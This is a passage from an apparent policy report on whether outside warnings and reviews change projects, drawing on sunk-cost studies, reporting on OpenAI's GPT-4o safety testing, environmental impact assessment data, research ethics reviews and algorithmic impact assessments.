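Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016) argue in *Collaborative partner or opponent* that decision-makers are more likely to heed a warning from someone they regard as a partner than from someone they regard as an opponent. Cuellar (2009) adds in his dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, that the deaf effect is more common in highly politicised settings and when managers have an illusion of control.

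Most outsiders start at a disadvantage. An advocacy group has no assigned role in the project, the developer may doubt its technical competence, and its past criticism makes it look like an opponent. A testing firm under contract has a role and usually some standing, so the developer could respond differently to the same fault depending on which of them reported it.

Amsterdam's experience fits this pattern but can't prove it. The city overrode the Participation Council's objections to Smart Check, yet acted on its own monitoring, which existed to find faults. However, the monitoring also drew on results from live applications, which the council never had, and this better evidence may fully explain why the city responded differently.

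An outsider can try to become more of a partner, but may then soften the message to protect the relationship. Outsiders have one advantage over staff, who may lose their jobs for speaking up. In one of the software cases, external auditors told the heads of technology and finance that they would walk out unless things changed, and the company made changes. This worked because the auditors had something to withdraw, which a group of benefit recipients seldom has.

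### When past spending is a reason to continue

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is often sensible to take past spending into account, for reasons involving information, reputation and limited funds.

Past spending can indicate how close success is. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of being impossible, and that if it is possible, success is equally likely to come at any of ten steps. At the start, the next step has a 5% chance of succeeding. After nine failed steps, the chance that the project is possible has dropped to one in eleven, or about 9%. But if it is possible, the tenth step must succeed, so that step also has about a 9% chance. A manager now has a better reason to pay for the tenth step than for the first, even though a critic would be correct to say that the project will almost certainly fail.

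Reputation is another reason. A company that drops projects easily will struggle to find partners and customers willing to commit to them. Observers also seem to reward persistence in individuals. In a Harvard dissertation, Umphres (2020) reports four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, who rated decision-makers as more competent, warm and confident for adding to an earlier investment. The pattern reversed when there was no earlier investment. Colleagues may therefore think less of a manager who follows the textbook advice to ignore sunk costs.

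Funds matter because money spent on A is no longer available for B. If the builder in the opening example had a total budget of 110, spending 90 would leave only 20. That is enough to finish A for 10 but not to switch to B for 30, even though switching would be worth more.

These arguments weaken the claim that a company must be irrational to persist, but they do less to justify its decision to the people affected. Protecting a manager's reputation benefits the manager and perhaps the company, but a welfare applicant gains nothing from it. A shortage of funds explains why a builder cannot afford the better system, but it doesn't settle whether the builder should release the worse one.

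### From students to companies

Most of the participants in these experiments were students who made one imaginary decision, alone, in a few minutes. Roth and colleagues report that the effect on decisions about projects was smaller in samples of non-students, so the student results probably exaggerate it. Training in economics does not reliably prevent the effect. Arkes and Blumer asked students to choose between two ski trips they had imagined paying for. Of 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that term, 20 chose the costlier trip, though they expected to enjoy it less. So did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics.

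Experienced people do show related effects. The bank managers in *Too Close to Quit* favoured projects near completion. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) found that having persisted with a bad project affects later escalation differently from having dropped a promising one too soon. A company's response to a late warning may therefore depend partly on which of these mistakes its managers remember making.

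Companies also differ from individuals in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effect. A board can overrule a manager, and colleagues who want the budget for their own projects have a strong reason to point out faults. But careers and bonuses may depend on the launch, and bad news has to pass through several people who would rather not deliver it. Desai and Chulkov's review of information systems research, *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, models rational and irrational escalation separately, though a real project can easily contain both. The experiments are good grounds for expecting some resistance to late findings, but they can't be used to estimate what share of launches goes ahead because of it.

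### The launch of GPT-4o

Most direct evidence from AI companies comes from journalism based on anonymous staff. The best-known case is GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. Employees said the company had sent invitations to a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week was long enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been tight and the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

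The schedule limited what testers could find out before the decision, and nothing described here shows anyone ignoring a finding. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2024 that the first results, based on incomplete data, had indicated that the model was safe enough, and that a later analysis found it exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. By then the public was using the model, and staff worked on a fix. The system card, OpenAI's published report on the model's tests and safeguards, placed persuasion just inside the "medium" band, a level at which company rules allowed release. Another month of testing might therefore have changed the model's safeguards without changing the decision to launch.

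OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to keep to the date, because Google was about to present its own products, so the case can be explained without a psychological bias. The company was willing to delay a feature it had already shown to the public. In June 2024 it postponed the new voice feature by a month, partly to improve the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content.

Testing time was still an issue in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Testers of GPT-4 had been given six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true for faults that testers already know how to look for, but it is less convincing for those that took an experienced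 person two months to notice.

A clearer example of a discounted warning came later that April, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The testers had an assigned role and worked with the company, advantages that most outsiders lack. But they could offer only an impression, and the numerical tests and a trial with users had looked good. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

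## Environmental impact assessment: what changes before and after a project is submitted

Finding out how often outside input changes a project at each stage requires a count of real cases, and a handful of product launches and laboratory decisions is too few. The longest record of such counts comes from environmental impact assessment (EIA). The United States introduced EIA through the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, and more than 190 countries now have some form of EIA law, as Retief, Bond and colleagues (2026) report in *The state of the art of environmental impact assessment (EIA)*.

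Environmental impact assessment (EIA) suits the question because the law sets when a developer must consult outsiders about a project, so researchers can compare the project before and after that point. Roads, harbours and power stations also resemble large pretraining runs in their long lead times and heavy spending. But a motorway is much harder to change after it opens than an AI system is after release, so evidence from EIA may understate how much late input can change an AI system.

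### Where each step falls in a project's design

In England the process starts with screening, when a planning authority decides whether a project needs an assessment. Motorways, oil refineries and nuclear power stations always do. Many other projects need one only if they are likely to have significant effects. Scoping then determines what the assessment should cover. The developer commissions a report on the project's likely effects, called an environmental statement, and the public comments on it. Finally the authority decides whether to grant consent and on what conditions. The Office for Environmental Protection, England's environmental watchdog, reports that only 332 of 395,624 planning applications in the year to March 2023 involved an environmental statement.

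By the time of screening, a developer normally has a site in mind and an outline of what to build there. Engineers keep working on the details while consultants write the environmental statement, so the statement may describe an outdated design. Cashmore and colleagues criticise procedures that assume the design will not change during this period. They cite research by Frost (1997) in which half of the projects changed after the statement was published. Such changes could make the statement's proposals for reducing harm obsolete.

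Public comment on the statement comes later still, after considerable expense. According to 2020 research quoted by the UK government, the average statement for a 500-home development costs £150,000 to £250,000, takes 8 to 18 months and runs to 4,350 pages.

The Danish public can comment earlier. *Mission Impossible*, by Kørnøv, Christensen and Nielsen, describes a process in which county officials carry out most assessments themselves. They hold one public hearing after the application arrives but before they draft the statement, and a second on the draft. The process takes about 22 months on average, and up to two and a half years for infrastructure.

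### How many projects change, and when

A group at Aalborg University that included Kørnøv and colleagues evaluated Danish EIA for the environment ministry between 2001 and 2003, studying documents from 36 projects and interviewing officials, consultants and applicants. *The Effect of Environmental Assessment on UK Local Planning Authority Decisions* (Wood and Jones, 1997) examined 40 planning decisions in a similar way. A Dutch study by ten Heuvelhof and Nauta (1997) used more than 600 telephone interviews about 100 projects.

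Two other studies asked practitioners about EIA in general rather than about particular projects. *Environmental Assessment in a Changing World* (Sadler, 1996) reports an international survey. The Office for Environmental Protection relied on the second study, *25 years of the UK EIA System* (Jha-Thakur and Fischer, 2016), when it judged how far EIA leads to better outcomes.

| Study | Evidence | Reported effect on projects |
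|---|---|---|
| Danish evaluation | Documents and interviews, 36 projects | About half changed before the formal application; over 90% changed during the process, mostly in minor ways |
| Wood and Jones, UK | Documents and interviews, 40 decisions | 31% changed only before the statement came out, 16% only after, 21% at both times, 32% never |
| ten Heuvelhof and Nauta, Netherlands | Over 600 telephone interviews, 100 projects | EIA affected the design in 52% and participants' opinions in 68% |
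| Sadler, international | 324 questionnaires | 56% called EIA very or moderately influential on redesign, 48% on the choice of site |
| Jha-Thakur and Fischer, UK | 181 questionnaires from 2011 | Main effect: limited changes (42%), extensive changes (13%), the greenest option (4%), none (2%) |

The British figures, which Cashmore and colleagues reproduce, imply that 52% of projects changed before the statement came out and 37% afterwards. They are not directly comparable with the Danish figures, which appear to show the reverse pattern, because the researchers divided the process at different moments. British developers submit the statement with their application, so "before" includes the months in which consultants were studying the site. Danish officials begin their assessment once the application arrives, so the same months count as "during". Only the Danish "half" refers to changes that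 developers made before the formal assessment started.

In the Dutch study, EIA affected the design, people's opinions or both in 79% of projects. This implies that it affected both in 41% and only opinions in another 27%. According to Sadler, the researchers counted an effect only if the developer, the authority and most of the other participants agreed on it.

Most of the changes were modest. In Sadler's survey, 72% of practitioners thought EIA was very or moderately influential on the conditions attached to consent, compared with 56% for redesign and 48% for the choice of site, which developers make first and can least easily revisit. Only 18% thought EIA always or often avoided irreversible changes.

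Denmark's mitigation measures, the steps that authorities require to reduce harm, show the same tendency. Kørnøv and colleagues found that few of them prevented a problem at its source, for example through cleaner technology. By far the most common were additions to an existing design. A noise screen beside a road may work well, but it doesn't change the road's route, much as a filter around a language model doesn't change the model.

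EIA rarely changes whether a project goes ahead. Wood and Jones studied 40 British decisions, and planning officers thought EIA had reversed one of them, which is the 3% mentioned in the first section. In 47% of cases the officers thought EIA had made no difference to the decision. In the remaining half it had other benefits, such as providing extra information or a basis for conditions. Refusals were also uncommon elsewhere. When the Netherlands Commission for EIA surveyed 14 jurisdictions in 1996, six reported that none of their assessed projects had been rejected, and no jurisdiction put the share above 20%.

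A small British study by Jones and Wood (1995) looked at ten projects that had reached a public inquiry, which is close to the last point at which evidence can affect the decision. The planning inspectors who heard the cases gave the EIA findings at least some weight in all ten. But the inspectors reported no cases in which a developer had modified a project before or during the inquiry because of those findings, and the developers reported only one.

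### Changing plans before anyone asks

*The Influence of EA on Proposal Planning and Design* reports Claire Gronow's interviews with 51 people involved in Australian environmental impact assessment (EIA), which she held to find out why and when developers change their plans. The interviewees included developers' managers, assessment officers, consultants and campaigners, and all of them said EIA frequently or always had some influence on design. Many developers made their changes before screening, the stage at which the authority decides whether an assessment is necessary.

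Their reasons were practical. They wanted to look responsible to the regulator, avoid an early verdict that the project was clearly unacceptable, and get approval faster. One assessment officer said developers recognise that if they don't deal with a problem themselves, "they may be forced to". Developers also cared about their reputation, especially in small towns, where neighbours remember a company's conduct for a long time. But they put cost first if a change threatened the project's finances.

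At this stage developers rely less on predictions than on baseline information, which describes what is already at the site. Gronow suggests that baseline information may matter more than prediction because it is available earlier, often from desk research or previous work nearby. This removes part of Collingridge's dilemma, since a road builder who wants to avoid damaging a wetland needs a map of it, and can use that map long before anyone could forecast the road's full effects.

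British practitioners also report early effects. Jha-Thakur and Fischer asked them whether developers' expectation of needing an EIA influenced the early stages of decision-making. About 10% answered "always", nearly a third "often", 38% "sometimes", and about a fifth "hardly ever" or "never".

Screening can prompt an informal assessment. *The ‘grey’ assessment practice of IA screening* surveyed 121 Danish practitioners and found that this was common and affected the outcome of screening, through attention to neighbours and protected zones. One motive was to save the cost of a full assessment, though practitioners also had environmental reasons. A project that needs no full assessment may become somewhat better, but the public loses the hearings that come with one.

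Developers make most of these early changes before any member of the public has commented, so the changes do not prove that early consultation works. Developers are responding to what an authority could do to them later. If consent became automatic, they would have much less reason to change anything, however early the meetings took place. A power to approve AI systems might have a similar effect, but an invitation to comment on a system would not carry the same threat.

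Most projects win approval, so it is unclear exactly what developers fear. Gronow found them very afraid of rejection but wondered whether they were really worried about an unscheduled delay. The difference matters to anyone who wants to copy the effect, because if delay is the threat, an authority could influence designs without ever refusing a project, and a reform that speeds up approvals could accidentally remove that influence.

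Anticipation also depends on someone in the company connecting the assessment to the design. Few of the organisations had a formal procedure for this. One project manager described separate pieces of work that people hoped would "magically come together". The manager also said that environmental staff complained that the engineers didn't understand, while the engineers complained that the environmental staff were holding them back. In a later review of the evidence, *Influence of EIA on project planning and design*, Gronow (2022) describes the overall influence as modest, highly variable and rarely transformational.

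### What public comments add

In the Danish evaluation, Kørnøv and colleagues identified 725 points across the 36 cases at which somebody tried to influence the project or have a particular effect assessed. More than 80% arose from the two public hearings. The share was higher in the industrial cases, where only 11 of 116 points came from the ordinary work of officials and politicians. Infrastructure projects averaged 47 points each, and livestock farms averaged seven.

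People commented on noise and smells, but also on landscape and wildlife. Officials were already dealing with many of these topics, but they learned something new from some comments. In the industrial cases, officials often described the landscape in the environmental statement but mostly judged only familiar problems such as smoke, smell and waste to be significant. The conditions they set were similarly narrow. The researchers suggest that officials lacked methods for assessing the less measurable effects and were unsure whether they could legally regulate them.

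A comment about the landscape could therefore succeed at the hearing and still be dropped before consent. Under the three conditions for a change, outsiders supplied specific knowledge and the choice was still partly open, but the official did not act on what they said. An earlier hearing would not have fixed this.

In Australia, Gronow found the formal comment stage very ineffectual. Communities often lacked the resources to take part, and by then developers could not make changes without major disruption. Assessors also discounted concerns outside the scope of the assessment. If that scope assumes the project will go ahead, an objection to the whole idea, like the Participation Council's objection to Smart Check, is especially likely to fall outside it.

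Campaign groups have adapted to this. According to Gronow, they limit their involvement in the process, join as late as possible and choose projects that fit their wider strategy, mainly to stop or delay those projects. This is understandable if comments rarely alter a design, but it means that developers hear less criticism early on, when they could still use it, and can more easily see every critic as an opponent.

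The length of the reports is another obstacle. Bond, Retief and colleagues (2024), in *What would environmental impact assessment look like if we started from scratch*, cite an average of 700 pages for American statements, although the rules set a limit of 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects. British statements for offshore wind farms had reached almost 10,000 pages by 2013. Few people can read that much, and they argue that readers with a firm opinion will pick out the evidence that supports it, a bias that more time to think may strengthen. They call their article a thought piece and admit that it probably reflects their own biases, so their explanation of how decision-makers read still needs to be tested.

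In the United States, commenters can also challenge an inadequate assessment in court. But in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies on what an assessment must cover. It also held that an agency approving a railway need not study the separate oil drilling and refining that the line might encourage. Opponents now have less chance of overturning an approval by arguing that the study was too narrow, so agencies have less legal reason to act on comments about these wider effects.

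### How far to trust the figures

Most of the evidence comes from people who work in EIA. Of the 324 questionnaires returned in Sadler's survey, 170 came from members of the profession's international association, a response rate of about 15%. The form took more than 40 minutes to complete, so those who responded may have been unusually committed to the process. In the 2011 British survey, consultants and public officials made up nearly two-thirds of respondents, and Jha-Thakur and Fischer found that the most experienced people were slightly more pessimistic about EIA's effectiveness.

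People also see more influence when they make the decision themselves. In a 1996 study by the UK's Department of the Environment, 80% of 15 planning officers thought EIA had some or much influence on consent. Of 22 consultees, the bodies whose views the officers had sought, only 37% agreed, and almost as many said they did not know. The officers may have noticed effects that outsiders could not see. But Cashmore and colleagues report that where British officers credited EIA with more than marginal influence, their own summary reports on the projects did not reflect it.

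Labels such as "major" and "minor" are no more reliable. One British study from 1993 classed 11% of projects as having major changes. Another, published three years later, classed 75% of the British modifications it examined as major, but it covered only six British statements. It found mostly moderate changes in Germany and mostly minor ones in Spain, but different researchers had judged each country. Sources also report different figures from the same study for the share of Dutch projects in which EIA had wider effects, such as lessons for future plans. Sadler gives 71%, while Cashmore and colleagues give 65%.

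Other errors would make EIA look weaker than it is. Suppose developers consider 100 projects, and the prospect of an assessment leads them to drop 10 and redesign 40 before they apply. A researcher who samples submitted projects will never see the 10 dropped projects. The 40 redesigned projects may look as if they had never changed, because companies document this early work poorly, as Gronow notes. Nobody seems to know how many developers withdraw.

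The single reversal among 40 British decisions misses this deterrence too, because the planning officers were judging only the versions that reached them.

However, developers may credit EIA with changes they would have made anyway to save money or comply with other laws. The Danish researchers concluded that the final requirements were not very different from those of ordinary environmental regulation. None of these studies compared assessed projects with similar projects that were not assessed, so they cannot show whether the changes would have happened without EIA.

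The data are also old. The counts of individual projects date from the 1990s and early 2000s, and the survey that the Office for Environmental Protection cites as a 2016 study was done in spring 2011. Practice could have improved since then as developers gained experience, but Retief and colleagues still list limited public engagement, political interference and poor follow-up among the weaknesses of EIA in 2026. Bond and colleagues add that its supporters have never been able to show that it is worth the time and expense. The UK government's *Environmental Outcomes Reports* response confirms that ministers intend to replace the current system in England.

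Poor implementation may be a more serious problem than timing. Staff at the Office for Environmental Protection proposed dropping a planned chapter on earlier assessment from its review of the English system because their research pointed to implementation as the greater obstacle. Their board paper describes weak use of planning conditions, common non-compliance, and little monitoring or enforcement. When the office asked practitioners what most needed to change, 64 chose better monitoring and feedback, 61 chose stronger monitoring after consent, 57 chose earlier attention to environmental design, and only 12 chose more public participation.

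Poor enforcement particularly weakens late input, because much of that input's effect comes through conditions attached to consent. If a developer moves a building before applying, the issue is usually resolved permanently. But a promise to limit noise or restore a habitat is worth something only if somebody later checks that the developer has kept it.

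## Technology assessment and reviews of AI projects before and during research

Technology assessment studies what a technology may do to society in order to inform decisions about it. Unlike most environmental impact assessments, it can begin before a research team has money, data or a working system. If outside input is effective because it comes early, reviews at that point should change decisions a great deal. Critics expect them to produce only vague or speculative worries, in line with the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict early in its development.

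### Grants that depend on a statement of risks

Research funders often ask applicants how their work will affect society, but they mostly ask about benefits. Applicants therefore have little incentive to mention harms, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out. University ethics boards in the United States protect the people who take part in a study, but federal rules require them to disregard the long-range effects of applying its results.

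In 2020 a group at Stanford University began requiring an Ethics and Society Review for grants from the university's AI institute. Researchers received no money until a panel of professors had finished reviewing their statement of the project's risks. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year.

Applicants wrote a page or more on the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. They also had to say what principles researchers in their field should follow to reduce these risks, and how their own design followed those principles. The organisers added this requirement because early applicants had listed risks and then argued that they were unlikely. The institute judged the proposals on merit and sent the panel the ones it wanted to fund. At least two professors read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from another.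 The panel then either cleared the project or asked the researchers to respond. It could advise against funding as a last resort, but the institute made the final decision.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals that year, six for large grants and 35 for small seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, three of them more than once. In the end it supported every project.

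One of the large projects aimed to build AI tutors. The panel asked how the team would avoid giving schools an excuse to replace teachers, and which students the data would include. It also pointed out that a system rewarded for keeping learners engaged might focus on those likely to stay anyway, at the expense of poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers promised to design for a classroom with a teacher present and to test the tutors with diverse groups. The panel released the project on the basis of these written commitments.

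In a survey of the seed-grant teams, 58% of researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project. This is the result people usually quote, but only 23 of the 35 teams replied, so the margin of error is wide. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* gives a range of 37% to 77%. Interviews with 16 of the researchers went into more detail and produced a lower figure.

| What the interviewee reported | Researchers |
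|---|---|
| A concrete change to the project | 4 |
| Too early to name a change, but expected an effect | 6 |
| No change | 5 |
| A change was possible in principle, but the data were already in hand | 1 |

Only four of the 16 researchers (25%) could name something they had changed. If all six undecided researchers later changed something, the total would rise to ten (63%). The largest change was still partly a plan. An engineering researcher said the team "might flip" its approach and make privacy the main research question, with well-being in buildings as just one application.

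A review before funding can still come too late, because academics often apply for money to continue work they have begun. The researcher who already had the data is one example.

The survey may also make the review look better than it was. Some researchers said they had applied to the programme because of the review, and nobody measured their attitudes beforehand. The panel members were outsiders to each project but worked for the same university, and the organisers acknowledge that they had not yet included affected communities.

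Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, told the US National Science Foundation that the review had covered more than 160 proposals, 250 researchers and $67 million in funding by late 2024. People identified bias as a risk in 80% of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%, but these figures don't measure how many designs changed.

### Review after the research is done

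By comparison, ethics review at AI conferences usually takes place after the experiments are over. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a reviewer can tick a box to flag an ethical concern. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, found 2,498 flagged papers, 1,857 of which were withdrawn or rejected. They found later public versions of 446 of these and compared them with the submissions to see what the authors had done about the concern.

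In 217 cases the authors had done nothing visible. In another 153 they had mainly changed the wording, for example by adding a discussion of harms. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had new methods or procedures, such as a safety evaluation, a consent process or the removal of details that identified people.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection, when new reviewers at another conference would judge the paper. One author they interviewed described peer review as "really about an editorial process".

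The gap between Stanford's 58% and the conference's 17% is weak evidence that early review is far more effective, because the Stanford researchers were describing their own work, while Nishi and colleagues checked manuscripts. The four interviewees out of 16 who could name a change are a fairer comparison. At a rate of 17%, about three would have done so, a negligible difference in a group this small. The conference figure also omits projects that authors abandoned because of a flag.

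The two reviews differed in power as well as timing. Stanford's panel could delay a grant until it was satisfied, whereas the conference reviewers lost all influence once they rejected a paper. An early review with no control over funding might do no better than a late one.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

Researchers make hundreds of small decisions between receiving a grant and publishing their results, and no panel sees them. Erik Fisher of Arizona State University developed midstream modulation as a way for outsiders to take part in these decisions. "Midstream" is the period when research is under way, while "upstream" discussions happen before a project begins. A social scientist joins the laboratory, observes how researchers make decisions and discusses those decisions with them as they come up.

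Fisher first tried this in a study lasting 33 months. He then ran a larger programme, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), in which social scientists, many of them doctoral students, ideally spent 12 weeks in each laboratory. They had a protocol for their regular conversations with researchers, built around the parts of a decision:

1. The pair look for an opportunity, which might be an experiment that isn't working or a choice the researcher is about to make.
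2. They list the considerations that bear on it, including goals, costs, safety and the people the work might affect.
3. They ask what alternatives the researcher has.
4. They discuss the likely outcome of each, and later return to what actually happened.

The social scientist doesn't recommend an answer, and the researcher can ignore the discussion. Repeating the exercise tends to lengthen the lists of considerations and alternatives.

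In Fisher's first study, one engineer was growing carbon nanotubes and could think of only one catalyst, ferrocene. During the discussions he thought of another, ferrofluid. The ferrocene experiment failed, but the ferrofluid began to work. According to slides published by CSPO, a science-policy centre at Arizona State, the engineer also changed how he disposed of material, altered his equipment and wrote safety rules. Fisher recorded greater awareness of wider issues in three researchers, but changes like these in only one.

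*STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes similar cases from the later programme. In one laboratory, a talk by the visiting social scientist, Daan Schuurbiers, started an argument about safety, and several people then went back to wearing lab coats. In another, a researcher called a discussion about nanomaterial disposal a waste of time, but soon afterwards he stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting about whether they were hazardous waste. The group could not settle the question. Another researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. He found nothing in the wet part of the cycle and switched to the dry part, an idea that had come up while he was using the protocol.

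Many scientists at first denied that they had anything to discuss. One laboratory director told a visitor, Shannon Conley, "We don't really make decisions around here." A participant in the same study later exclaimed, at the end of an exercise, that something he was doing was a decision after all. Outside input can work only if a choice is open and the person making it notices that it is a choice.

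The programme eventually covered 30 laboratory studies in 13 countries. In his final report to the National Science Foundation, Fisher says that 66% of them recorded practical adjustments to procedures or research directions. The results varied sharply with how often the visitors used the protocol:

| Use of the protocol | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
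| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| Not used to structure the work | 8 | 0 |

Fisher's combined figure of 90% for the 22 studies that used the protocol implies the nine in the middle row. A contrast of 11 out of 11 with none out of eight is hard to attribute to chance, but the protocol may not have caused it, because the visitors chose whether to use it. Scientists who welcomed a visitor would have been more willing both to sit through regular sessions and to change their habits. The visitors also recorded the changes themselves, and those who had chosen other methods may have been looking for something else.

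Most of the documented changes are small, and some clearly served the scientist's own interest. One laboratory cut nearly 15 hours from a treatment process. Eighteen months after Schuurbiers left his second laboratory, its director told him that some of the changes had not lasted. Those that did were related to what the graduate students wanted from their research.

The sociologist Brian Wynne, commenting on Schuurbiers's work, described a much larger shift in research on genetically modified organisms. He attributed it mainly to public controversy between about 1996 and 2004, when protesters destroyed publicly funded field tests. Social scientists were also involved, but he thought they mattered less. Conversations at the bench seem well suited to changing how scientists run an experiment, but not which experiments a field pursues.

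An AI company could copy the method used in Fisher's programme fairly easily, since its engineers also make many small decisions about data and tests. But it would have to let an outsider sit among its staff for weeks, and the laboratories in the programme mostly worked in other fields, such as nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience.

### The balloon trial that never flew

Some reviews in the middle of research include an approval gate, a point that a project may not pass until someone with the power to refuse has agreed. A British project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), had such a review. It began in 2010 with money from three public research councils. Its scientists wanted to know whether particles high in the atmosphere could reflect enough sunlight to cool the planet, and they planned to spray water through a hose from a balloon one kilometre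 up.

The trial posed little danger. A presentation published by the US National Academies described it both as a balloon spraying water over Cambridgeshire and as Britain's first field trial of climate-engineering technology. The second description worried the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which made the trial conditional on a "stage gate", a review by a panel. An aerospace engineer, an atmospheric scientist, a member of a civil society group and two social scientists sat on the panel.

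Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten later set out the panel's five criteria in a paper on responsible innovation. The team had to show that it had dealt with the safety risks, complied with regulations, explained the project clearly, considered how others might use the results, and found ways to learn what the public thought. In June 2011 the panel was satisfied on the first two and asked for more work on the other three. The council postponed the trial that autumn, and the team cancelled it in 2012, though the rest of the project continued.

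The people involved gave different reasons for the cancellation. According to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*, the project leader, Matthew Watson, cited the lack of any international agreement on governing such research and a possible conflict of interest over a patent. Two members of the team had applied for a patent on the hose system before SPICE started, and their colleagues learned of it about a year into the project. According to The Conversation, the applicants had disclosed the patent to the funding councils before the councils awarded the £1.6 million grant, and there was no suggestion that they had acted improperly.

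Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the team and one of the patent applicants, stressed the delay, telling Physics World that the council had still not let the project through the gate and that "we've decided we've had enough of waiting". The researchers behind the review framework credited it with the withdrawal of the trial in *Governing science and technology responsibly*, a submission to the REF, Britain's assessment of university research. Universities gain money and standing from evidence of impact in the REF, so the researchers had a reason to claim as much as they could.

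No one on the panel refused permission, and the patent might have caused trouble without any review. But the review delayed the flight long enough for the other problems to matter. Without it, the team would probably have flown in 2011. The review was therefore a large part of the reason the balloon did not fly, though it worked through delay rather than a verdict on the technology. Gronow suspected that delay was also the real threat in Australian environmental assessment.

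### Assessments before a public body uses an algorithm

Governments have begun to require a similar check on their own algorithms, called an algorithmic impact assessment. This is a structured study of an automated system's likely effects on people, usually done as a long questionnaire.

Canada's federal government introduced an algorithmic impact assessment through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. Officials complete a questionnaire about the system, the decisions it will affect and its safeguards, and their answers determine an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter duties, such as independent review and more human involvement in decisions. Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and then publish the result.

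This timing is good in principle, since the first round comes while the design is still open and the second can catch later changes. Strong safeguards can also lower a system's score, which gives officials a reason to add them early, or at least to overstate them. But a published questionnaire contains officials' final description of the system. Without the earlier answers and designs, a reader can't tell whether the assessment changed anything.

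Dutch experience suggests that assessments can easily happen later than intended. In 2021 Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment for the interior ministry. Lawyers, technical staff and managers use it together to weigh an algorithm's benefits against its effects on fundamental rights. In *FRAIA in action*, Straatman, Muis and colleagues (2024) report on 15 pilots at Dutch public bodies, including the tax administration, the military police and several cities.

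Almost all the participants chose an algorithm that they had already developed or put into use, to check whether they had covered the risks. The form is also meant for algorithms that an organisation is only considering. Straatman and colleagues note that a late session tends to reopen questions that the development team answered weeks or months before. The assessment can guide the design of a new project, but near the end of a project it mainly informs the decision on whether to go ahead. Some participants had not worked out beforehand whether it would inform any decision.

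It is unclear whether the pilots changed any algorithm. One participant said the assessment had "brought things to light" that required action. In some cases the discussion exposed ethical problems serious enough that the group took them back to the people responsible. Straatman and colleagues do not report how many algorithms, if any, were redesigned or withdrawn, and the Utrecht team did not normally have access to the completed forms.

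The sample is also skewed towards favourable results. Every organisation volunteered, and the organisers had trouble finding enough volunteers. Volunteers were unlikely to bring their most controversial systems, so the pilots provide little evidence about what would happen to such systems. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector*, a later journal article, draws on the same 15 cases and so adds no independent evidence.

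People from outside government had a limited part in these assessments. The form lists a citizens' panel as a possible participant, but some organisations asked what it would add. External software developers attended some sessions and helped explain how an algorithm worked. If only officials and their suppliers carry out an assessment, it may still improve the system, but it doesn't give affected people a say.

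The European Union imposes a comparable duty in Article 27 of its AI Act. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before they first use a high-risk system, they must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do and what they will do if things go wrong. They must notify a regulator of the results but don't need its approval.

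Article 27 places this duty on the organisation that uses the system, which has often bought it from someone else. By then the developer has chosen the target and the data. The buyer can add a safeguard, restrict the system's use or decline to use it, but usually can't redesign it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest. With either date, the duty is too new for there to be evidence of its effects.

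### Are early concerns too vague to use?

Several researchers who went through the Stanford review found the instructions vague. One engineer said it was very difficult to "poke holes in your own story" without specific questions, such as whether a system discriminates on a protected characteristic. A medical researcher wanted help deciding how serious each concern was, which the panel did not provide.

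The organisers later gave applicants a template with example risks and more pointed questions, such as whose interests the project leaves out. Working from the examples, a team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised that someone could use its tool to design poisons. The researchers promised to monitor the tool's use, and the panel pressed them to do more. After consulting policymakers, companies and other scientists, they concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and asked the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. Applicants' first answers may therefore be vague because the question is too general, and better questions can partly solve the problem.

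Vagueness is also a problem in late reviews. AI conferences ask for impact statements, which authors write after finishing the research. *Atomist or holist?* lists a lack of guidance and a lack of purpose among the weaknesses of these statements.

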